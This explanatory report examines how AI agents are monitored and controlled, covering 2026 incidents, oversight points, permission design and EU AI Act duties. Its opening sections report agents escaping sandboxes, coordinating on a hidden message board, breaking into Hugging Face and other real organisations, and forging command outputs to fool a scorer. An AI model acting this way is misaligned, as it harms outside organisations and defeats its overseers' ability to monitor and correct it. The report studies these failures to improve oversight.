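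The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates the report to 10 September. Other cases in the report show how little time a developer has. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group went from first accessing an enterprise software company to stealing its data in bulk within hours. In another break-in, they went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. By contrast, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys.

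### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software weaknesses. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from each other. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had set up and used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents took credentials, gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

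OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had several chances to notice earlier:

- On 26 May, agents in a training run got onto the internet without permission, and others used strangers' exposed login tokens on Hugging Face. At around the same time, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents using a package store (a server from which they installed software) as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.
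- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the package store offline, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed the warning signs and failed to act on them. That is a little harsh on its response on 5 July, which was quick. But OpenAI resumed the tests two days later, when the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

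Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before the developer did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to notice agents breaking into its own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the intervening five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, and it had also come across the address of OpenAI's package store. By comparing their findings, the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack.

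OpenAI therefore learned of its own agents' involvement nine days after the intrusion began and a week after Hugging Face had ended it. This was almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May.

OpenAI has since set much shorter time limits. It is extending a monitor that reads models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The agents took almost 13 hours after their first command on Hugging Face's systems to gain control of several parts of them, so a response within an hour would have prevented much of the damage.

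OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and some acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident at length. And on 27 June staff did get an alert, investigated it and let the run continue, so the rule about pausing is probably the more important change.

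### Three months in unread transcripts

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three intrusions by the next day. It began telling the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached before publication had noticed nothing.

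The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. Claude then treated real organisations as part of the exercise:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four separate runs it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
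- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

Much of the evidence was in what the models wrote. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its reasoning that the target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not on the real internet. A monitor that looked for such statements during the tests could have alerted someone within minutes. The unreleased model noticed its mistake and ended its attack, but Anthropic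 learned of the attack only from the July review.

Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring would have caught the problem sooner and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. The speed of the review supports this, since Anthropic found the earliest intrusions within two days of deciding to look, after they had gone unnoticed for about three months.

The Australian case adds a second kind of delay, between the developer learning of an intrusion and the affected organisation hearing of it. A developer's agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The developer learned of this in August, but the government didn't hear until 10 September, between ten and forty days later. An organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion can't change its passwords or check what an agent reached, so this delay can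 do as much harm as the first. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, and Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations affected by its tests.

### What the developer controlled

When the spies used Claude, Anthropic controlled the model and could see what passed through its own systems, but the spies chose the targets and ran the software that directed the campaign. Anthropic had to infer their purpose from their requests, and its main remedy was to ban their accounts. The API chokepoint is meant for this situation. Anthropic found the spies and shut them out, but only after they had stolen data.

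OpenAI and Anthropic had far more control over their own agents. They chose the tasks, ran the models, had the full transcripts and could stop a run without asking a customer. OpenAI also ran the sandboxes and the network, while Anthropic relied on Irregular for part of the environment. The agents escaped through a weakness in a supporting server in one case and an open internet connection in the other. The incidents lasted as long as they did because nobody read the transcripts in time, or because staff misjudged an alert. Better limits on the network and on agents' permissions might have prevented both incidents, regardless of what happened at the API.

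The Hugging Face intrusion is poor evidence that the controls on customers' use of an API have failed. OpenAI had switched off the filters it applies to customers to measure what the models could do without them, and Anthropic had done the same. Both say their normal safeguards would have flagged or blocked what the agents did.

OpenAI supports this with early experiments. Its customer filters would have flagged the models' answers in the ExploitGym test as unsafe. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a second model that reviews risky tool calls. This reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked. With Codex's harness and standing instructions, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

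The last result is impressive, but it depends on a harness that OpenAI wrote. Deployers who write their own harness can leave out the instructions and the reviewing model and still use the same model through the API. OpenAI's filters would then have to detect the attack from the requests. They might detect an attack as blatant as those in ExploitGym, where the task itself is to attack software. An agent that starts on an ordinary task and breaks into something along the way would be harder to detect.

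The developers' own incidents weaken one argument for oversight through the API, that a company with complete records will notice harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had more complete records of these agents than they have of most customers' agents, but the harm still went unnoticed for days or months.

### What the transcripts could settle

The stored transcripts made it possible to reconstruct these incidents in great detail, which is a fair argument for hosted models. If a stranger had run the same agents on downloaded weights, Hugging Face would have had little more than its own logs to work from.

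Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's investigation shows how much such records can reveal. The three researchers, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them identify the agent that started the board and another that later gave out hundreds of assignments. They could also show when agents joined the attack and what reasons those agents gave.

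Nobody could read all of this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, and warn that these agents were often unreliable. The researchers had to estimate when individual actions happened because the transcripts did not include times. Working from an initial set of about 285 transcripts, they mistook the name of a leading agent for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned of the mistake on their third visit, when OpenAI gave them a much larger set.

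Some of the records were false. The agents wrongly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a command appear to return something it hadn't. The researchers found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples were small tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding unless OpenAI and the researchers are describing different runs.

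They also differ on the motive. OpenAI describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would address only the first motive.

Outsiders can learn little from the independent investigation about why OpenAI noticed so late, because OpenAI set a scope that excluded the events in May, the effectiveness of the safeguards and its own response. The explanation of the decision on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether training caused the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation of that kind to take weeks or months.

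A developer may not be able to reconstruct what a customer's agent did, because the customer may hold important parts of the record, or those parts may not exist. A reconstruction helps prevent the next intrusion, but it doesn't return stolen data.

### The cases nobody has counted

The table contains only incidents that somebody discovered and disclosed. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, but has described only a few cases in detail. It says it chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or new, and that they aren't typical.

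Discovery also depended on what other companies disclosed. Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI recognise its own agents, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its transcripts, where it found three intrusions in 141,006 runs. If OpenAI had stayed quiet, Anthropic might still not have found the intrusions from April. Anthropic has urged other developers to do similar reviews. A developer that never does one will have nothing to report, and may look safer than one that searched and found intrusions.

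The missing cases could make detection look either slower or faster. The longest delays are the most likely to be missing, because nobody has found those incidents yet. Quick successes are missing too, because when a filter refuses the first request of an attack, there is no intrusion and usually no report. The table therefore can't show the average delay or the share of attacks that developers stop in time.

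Developers could provide better figures by publishing the time between the first harmful request and the ban for every account they ban for hacking. But a company that deletes ordinary logs after 30 days may be unable to date the start of a longer campaign. This could be one reason Anthropic gave no start date for either of its customers' operations.

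## Where else can an agent's actions be watched or stopped?

Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents a week before OpenAI found out the agents were its own. Hugging Face didn't need to see their prompts, because the agents were running commands on its servers. An agent's actions always pass through software other than the model, and whoever runs that software can log or refuse them.

These other points matter most when no request reaches the API. In the earlier example of the full disk, the nightly script that the agent left behind deleted some signed contracts without any request to the model's host. Suppose the backup folder had been on a separate storage service that the company's server reached over the network. There would then have been five other places to notice or prevent the deletion:

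| Point | What it shows that the API doesn't | What it can block beforehand | Who has to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness | The tool's real code, and whether a person approved the call | Any tool call, including one that the host let through | The deployer, or the company that supplies the harness |
| The deployer's computer and network | Programs, file changes and connections, including those of scripts that run without the model | A program, a change to a protected file, or a connection to an unapproved address | The deployer |
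| The agent's credentials | Which account acted, when, and on what | Anything the credential doesn't permit, and everything once it expires | Whoever issues the credential, and the service that checks it |
| The service that receives the action | The actual effect on its own data | The action itself | The owner of the service |
| The cloud that runs the agent | The machines, storage and connections that the agent uses | A connection, or the whole machine | The cloud company, with settings that the deployer chooses |

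The harness plays no role after the agent's job ends, so it could have stopped the script only by blocking the command that scheduled it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check in the company's coding harness that, by default, blocks scheduled jobs the user hasn't asked for. The employee's instruction to "stop it filling up again" was vague, so Claude might have had to ask before scheduling the script.

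The server could have recorded every deletion. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists ready-made products for such logging, including Microsoft's Defender for individual computers and Amazon's CloudWatch for its cloud. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that deployers should extend such monitoring to the documents an agent retrieves, the tools it calls and the results it gets back.

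Unlike a log, a more restricted credential could have saved the contracts. If the agent's credential for the storage service had expired at the end of the job, the script would have failed on its first night, which would also have stopped the regular deletions the employee wanted. Permission to delete only files made by the backup program would have protected the contracts and let the regular deletions continue.

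The storage service could have kept deleted files for a few weeks so the company could restore them. A receiving service can protect its data even if the deployer has taken no precautions, and without identifying the model behind the agent. But the only activity visible to the service would have been a valid account deleting old files, as it had every night for a month.

The cloud company could have shut down the whole server, which helps when an agent won't stop. But it has little reason to check which files a customer's program deletes.

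### Blocking a tool and blocking an action

Many deployers start by restricting tools in the harness, which is the easiest place to do it. Pinto and colleagues, who built Zup's coding agent, CodeGen, report that blocking direct file deletion achieved nothing while the agent could still delete files by running shell commands through its general command tool. They concluded that a restriction has to cover every tool that can produce the same effect.

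Zup can block the command tool entirely or block only particular commands. Blocking particular commands has a similar weakness, since an agent that can write code can delete a file without using a blocked command. A limit on the agent's account is harder to get around. If the operating system doesn't let the account delete files in a folder, the deletion fails whichever tool the agent tries.

Zup also wanted the agent to read each file before editing it, but put this rule only in the model's instructions. Such a rule makes bad edits less likely, but the model can still edit a file without reading it first.

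Deployers may not be setting many limits of any kind. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public code repositories. Fewer than 1% declared limits on permissions, compared with 33% of the files that control automated building and testing on GitHub. This evidence is weak because the program that searched for these declarations was unreliable and found only 31 genuine ones. Deployers may also have set limits elsewhere, such as in the settings on each user's computer.

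### Rules over sequences of actions

Ordinary access control permits or blocks each kind of action, usually without regard to what the agent has already done. An agent that is allowed to read the customer database and send email can therefore leak the database, even though each step is permitted.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take the agent's path into account, meaning the sequence of steps it has completed. In slightly simplified form, each rule is a function:

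π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent's identity, *P* is its path so far, *s* is its proposed next action, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Access control is a special case that depends only on *A* and the type of action. It returns 0 if the type is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it isn't.

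Suppose a company rates its data from 0 (public) to 10 (most sensitive). Its rule scores an outgoing email by taking the highest rating among the data the agent has read so far and dividing it by 10. The company blocks any action that scores above 0.5. An agent that has read only a price list rated 1 can email a supplier, because the score is 0.1. If it then opens the salary file, rated 8, the same email scores 0.8 and the company's software blocks it. The rule prevents some leaks, but it also blocks some harmless messages, because the email may contain nothing about salaries.

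The shared record is necessary when two agents break a rule together. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisers' knowledge of a pending merger from its traders. If an advisory agent reads the merger file and then gives the trading agent a task, each agent's own path may show nothing wrong. The shared record shows that the advisory agent has read restricted data, so a rule can stop it from contacting the trading agent.

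A rule can also require that the path include an approval. Such a rule would have stopped the retailer's agent from uploading 80,000 customer records, because the only sign of approval was an old note in its memory.

When several rules apply, the paper combines their scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If two rules score an action 0.3 and 0.4, the combined score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58, so the company in the example would block an action that neither rule would block alone. The formula gives the true probability only if the rules are independent, and two rules that react to the same salary file would count it twice. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set of rules could block useful work in this way, and recommend running new rules without enforcement at first to see what they would block.

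The software that applies the rules can keep a few running facts, such as the highest rating so far and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path at every step. But it can block an action only if every action has to pass through it first. A company that rents an agent from a supplier may receive only the logs, in which case it can apply the same rules only after the agent has acted.

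Agents that write code are the main difficulty. If an agent writes one script that reads the salary file and emails it, the software may detect only a single step, "run script", and miss the two actions inside it. Kaptein and colleagues suggest restricting such agents to a sandbox that reports what the code does. They also accept that an agent with long-term memory could learn to keep each step's score low while still reaching a forbidden result.

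The paper contains no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing this kind of software. Kyvvu's scores are still severity ratings, because nobody has enough labelled records to convert them into probabilities. Even so, the argument that some violations exist only in the sequence of actions is sound, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion about its long-running agents.

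### Agent identifiers and activity logs

The storage service in the first example couldn't distinguish whether a person, a script or an agent had deleted the contracts. Alan Chan and colleagues addressed this kind of problem in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which considers agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows the receiving party that an agent is involved, and can also show which agent it is and who is responsible for it. An activity log records what the agent did so that someone can reconstruct it later.

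An identifier helps only if the receiver can verify it, because otherwise one agent could pose as another. Kaptein and colleagues propose that each organisation register its agents with an owner, a purpose and a hash (a short code calculated from the agent's instructions and tools). If anyone changes the instructions, the hash no longer matches and the agent can't start until somebody registers it again. But the hash wouldn't reveal a false note in the agent's memory.

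Someone also has to read the logs. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials about how their agencies supervise digital projects. Compliance teams got involved at specific points, such as the start of a project or the use of new data, and generally didn't monitor projects after approving them. Some officials said they had reduced a project's scope before those teams saw it. Six people on one training course can't represent a whole public sector, but this kind of supervision would suit agents badly, because an agent can do something that needs attention at any time. The paper concludes that the departments using the agents will have to do much of the supervising.

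Technical standards for this are at an early stage. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it aims to support industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, and to advance research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury reports that CAISI also arranged sessions to hear from finance, health care and education about the difficulties of using agents.

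Another part of NIST proposed a project on agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked how organisations could apply existing standards for identifying users and granting permissions to agents. It took comments until 2 April on questions including how to log agents' actions and prevent a party from later denying an action it took. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST still describes the project as "potential". Companies that want verifiable agent identifiers therefore have no finished NIST guide to follow yet, though they can adapt the standards they already use for employees and programs.

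### Do people check what they approve?

Deployers often rely on a person to approve risky actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make this job very hard. The user must judge a stream of technical steps that arrive faster than anyone can study, while also pursuing their own goal. After many routine requests, people stop paying close attention, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

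The problem may grow as agents improve. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators of automated systems lose the skills they need to take over when the automation fails. A programmer who has let an agent write all the code for a year may no longer be able to spot its mistakes.

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work, which suggests they do object when they have something larger to judge, though some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks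 switched off altogether.

Anthropic also directly tested whether people pay attention to permission requests. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, consistent with approval fatigue. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught only six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped just under 90%.

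The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own systems might do better. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check, called auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions instead of the user. It introduced auto mode in March, made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August, and announced the same default for most of its apps in October.

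That classifier is weaker on real mistakes than on staged ones. In an earlier test, it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

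Programmers at Zup usually began by approving each edit and command, then later let the agent work alone. Pinto and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, but it could also be fatigue. They don't report whether that trust was justified.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies. Reviewers could write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or judge a batch of related actions together. Organisations could rotate reviewers and make sure that the person approving an action doesn't benefit from it. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice them, much as Anthropic's experiment did, although this means monitoring staff. Mitchell and colleagues argue that clearer explanations wouldn't be enough, because tired people don't read explanations closely either.

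The evidence supports asking people for approval less often and about larger decisions. A person can reasonably judge a plan, a payment or the deletion of a database, but when asked to approve 200 shell commands, they will mostly click through without judging each one.

### Is ordinary security enough?

One view is that agents need few new safeguards. On this view, if deployers gave each agent its own account with narrow permissions, restricted its network access and kept logs, most harm would be impossible or easy to trace. NIST's proposal starts from a similar idea, that existing identity standards can apply to agents. Permissions have the advantage of working without anyone having to guess what the agent intends. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack an outside company, whether it is malicious, confused or following planted instructions. The developers' own incidents in 2026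 support this view, since better network limits might have prevented them.

The opposing view is that only the model's host sees enough to infer purpose. A network log may show that 2 GB of data left a server, but the request to the model may include the reason. In Anthropic's work on auto mode, for example, a version of the classifier that saw only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. It needed the users' messages to tell which actions they had requested.

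The same test counts against the word "only", because the harness also has the users' messages. It may also have information that need not appear in a request, such as whether the server is live or whether a manager approved the export. The classifier did worse when Anthropic added the model's own explanations and the tools' results, so more information doesn't always lead to better judgement. Unlike an honest deployer, the host can read reasoning that some developers hide from their customers, and can compare one customer's requests with another's.

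Ordinary security probably gives more protection than monitoring at the API when the deployer is honest, applies it, and adds rules for sequences in which two permitted steps are dangerous together. It can also prevent accidents that the host would never hear about, such as the nightly deletion.

A dishonest deployer runs the harness, the computer and the network, and can switch off every control on them. The remaining checks belong to the model's host, the cloud company and the service under attack. For example, if a criminal's agent logs in to a company's mail server with a stolen password, the server accepts the password without detecting that an agent is using it. The model's host may see an instruction to try a list of passwords, but can't be sure whose they are or whether the owner agreed to a test.

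The mail server and the host could settle the question by comparing records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did after the intrusion. To do that during an attack, the mail server would first have to identify the host. A verified agent identifier could make that possible, but a criminal who runs the harness has good reason to omit it. The mail server would then have to refuse agents without an identifier, which is practical only if it can distinguish them from people.

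## Who is legally responsible for monitoring an agent?

A cloud company, a router or a deployer may be able to stop an agent without a legal duty to monitor it. The most detailed law on the subject is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It also covers companies based elsewhere, including American developers, if they offer AI models or systems in the EU.

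### The roles in the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definitions. A provider is an organisation that develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. OpenAI is therefore the provider of its models, and a software company that builds an agent on one of them is the provider of that agent, which counts as an AI system. A company that builds an agent purely for its own use can also be a provider. "Deployer" has almost its usual meaning in the Act, but excludes people who use an agent privately.

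Most duties to oversee an agent apply only to "high-risk" systems, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). An agent can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as employment or education. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that sorts invoices probably isn't.

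A general-purpose agent could do either job. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, such an agent is high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer doesn't help if the rest of the material suggests those uses are feasible. Classification is often difficult. In a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI, experts couldn't decide how to classify nearly 40% of them.

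The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. The EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

| Role in the Act | Usual counterpart | Main duties that bear on monitoring | Start date |
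|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The developer | Tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. For the most capable models, also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The company that builds the agent | Design the agent so that people can oversee and stop it, review experience of its use, and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
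| Deployer of a high-risk system | The deployer | Assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The Act has no separate role for a host. The closest role is that of a distributor, which makes somebody else's AI system available in the EU, but that definition doesn't mention models. The Commission treats agents as systems because they usually have some form of interface. It is less clear whether a cloud company or router that sells plain API access to a model is distributing a system. If it isn't, it may have no monitoring duties under the Act for that service. A cloud company that sells a finished agent under its own name would be that agent's provider.

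A voluntary Code of Practice says what the developers of the most capable models should do. Regulators presume that a developer that follows it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. The Code requires these developers to keep gathering information after release to judge whether a model's risks are still acceptable. But it gives them considerable freedom in how they do this, so a developer could probably rely largely on incident reports and user feedback instead of examining each customer's requests.

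### Can the company that builds an agent oversee it?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act gives the hardest part of oversight to companies that may lack the information to do it. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its output and stop it safely. To do that for an agent, the provider needs to know how the underlying model tends to fail. The model's developer knows the most about this, but the Act only requires developers to give other companies a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. A developer could meet that standard with a list of strengths and a few general caveats.

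They also argue that deployers, who are closest to what the agent does, have the lightest duties. In their reading, a system's provider has to specify oversight measures, but the deployer doesn't have to carry them out.

The text of the Act only partly supports this last claim. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must take measures to ensure they follow the provider's instructions, and a provider can put its oversight measures in those instructions. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording makes little sense unless deployers are expected to implement the measures. But this requirement is not explicit, and a deployer could argue that an elaborate approval system goes beyond instructions for use.

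The argument about information is stronger, although the law offers some help. Developers must supply the information other companies need to comply with their own duties, and a company that doesn't receive it can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. If a company changes the purpose of an existing system in a way that makes it high-risk, that company becomes the system's new provider under the Act, and the original provider must cooperate with it. As amended by the Digital Omnibus, the Act specifies that this cooperation includes supplying technical documents, describing known failure modes and giving access for testing.

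This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. It also concerns providers of systems, so it may not help a company that builds an agent directly on a model.

Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the Code contains little about supervising agents in use. It lists tools for identifying agents and monitoring incidents as possible safeguards, but doesn't require them. Its provisions on testing go further, since developers must examine how a model behaves with tools and assess the risk that people lose control of it. Such tests can reveal that a model tends to delete files without permission, but they can't detect when a particular customer's agent has done so.

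To oversee an agent, the deployer therefore needs records of what the agent did as well as better information about the model, and a cloud company or router may hold some of those records. Article 14's stop button can halt an agent, but it can't restore a deleted file and might not stop a script that the agent has already scheduled.

### Should the developer or the deployer have the final say?

The Act mostly specifies duties and doesn't settle who should have final authority when a developer and a deployer disagree. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares giving that authority to the developer, which knows most about the model's dangers, with giving it to the deployer, which knows the circumstances of each action and is accountable for the result.

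Wang prefers that the deployer oversee ordinary business decisions. If an agent is about to send a document to an outside law firm, for example, the deployer can check whether the firm is an approved recipient and whether anyone authorised the transfer, but the developer usually can't. The developer would still decide whether a dangerous model should be released. If an action raises both kinds of concern, Wang thinks the deployer and the developer should each have a say.

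Wang recommends a scheme called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions to make the deployer's authority work in practice. The deployer's software checks whether an important action is allowed, records the assumptions behind it, obtains any necessary approval and notes the outcome. This record is tied to the action rather than to one vendor's session, so the deployer can keep it after changing models or harnesses.

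The argument from local knowledge is persuasive, because the retailer whose agent uploaded 80,000 customer records could have checked what its manager had approved, and the model's host couldn't. But Wang's argument depends on the deployer wanting to prevent harm. Wang answers the objection that some deployers are careless, but not the objection that some are criminals, who authorise their agents' actions themselves and may never be held responsible for the results.

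Even an honest deployer doesn't bear all the consequences of its agent's mistakes. If the agent deletes a client's records, the client bears that loss, even if the deployer loses the client's business. A deployer's authority may also not fully cover its agent's dealings with other organisations' agents. Reid and colleagues explain that the available controls then depend increasingly on shared rules and public infrastructure.

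Wang's supporting evidence is open to other readings. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems that they didn't fully control. Wang takes this as a reason to give deployers more authority, but the survey could equally show that many deployers aren't ready to use that authority. Wang also finds that most of the public frameworks in the comparison favour deployers, but several, including those from NIST and Canada, are voluntary government recommendations.

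Wang scores the two answers on six criteria, and the developer scores higher only on seeing the model's dangers early. Two of the other criteria, portable controls and complete records of each action, are features the recommended scheme was designed to provide. Wang acknowledges being closer to that scheme than to its rivals, which creates a risk of bias.

### When an agent deletes a client's records

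Suppose a recruitment firm in Vienna uses an agent to rank job applicants for its clients. The firm's programmers built the agent on an American developer's model. The firm buys access through a router, which forwards each request to a cloud company that hosts the model, so the developer receives none of the traffic. One night in January 2028, while merging duplicate files, the agent deletes all of one client's applicant records.

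The firm is the agent's provider because it built the agent for its own use, and it is also the deployer. The agent is probably high-risk because it ranks job applicants, and the high-risk duties are in force by January 2028.

| Party | Logging | Intervening | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment firm | Must keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them | Must assign people who can stop the agent, and suspend it if it presents a risk | Must tell the national authority if this is a serious incident |
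| Router | No clear duty | No clear duty | No clear duty |
| Cloud company | No clear duty | No clear duty | No clear duty |
| Model's developer | Has no traffic from the firm to log | Can't see the command | Must report a serious incident if it can be linked to the model |

The Act may not require anybody to report the deletion. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A regulator would have to decide whether digital records are property, or whether losing applicants' files breached their rights. If the client restores everything from a backup the next morning, the deletion probably isn't serious enough.

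The model's developer might never hear about the incident. Article 26 requires a deployer to inform the provider of the system first, but here that provider is the recruitment firm itself. The article doesn't mention the provider of the model. The developer has a separate duty to report serious incidents, but it can only report those it learns about.

Even if everyone agrees that the incident is serious, they may not be able to tell what caused it. The model could have made a mistake, the firm's harness could have given it a misleading instruction, or the router could have altered a command on the way back. To rule out the router, an investigator would need to compare the firm's logs with the cloud company's. The six-month rule covers only logs that the firm controls, so the cloud company may have deleted its copy after 30 days or never kept one.

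It is also unclear whether the firm should have prevented the deletion. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the agent, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. An ordinary deployer could check the provider's instructions on deletions. This firm wrote its own instructions, so it largely set the standard by which a regulator would judge it, although Article 14 limits how low that standard could be.

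As evidence of oversight, the privacy association IAPP looks for a named reviewer with authority to act, a defined trigger for intervening, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happened. It warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. If the firm had named a reviewer but hadn't alerted them when the agent deleted files in bulk, its defence would be weak.

The investigation could involve two regulators as well. National authorities generally supervise high-risk systems, while the AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. If the firm had bought an agent made by the model's developer, the AI Office would supervise both the agent and the model.

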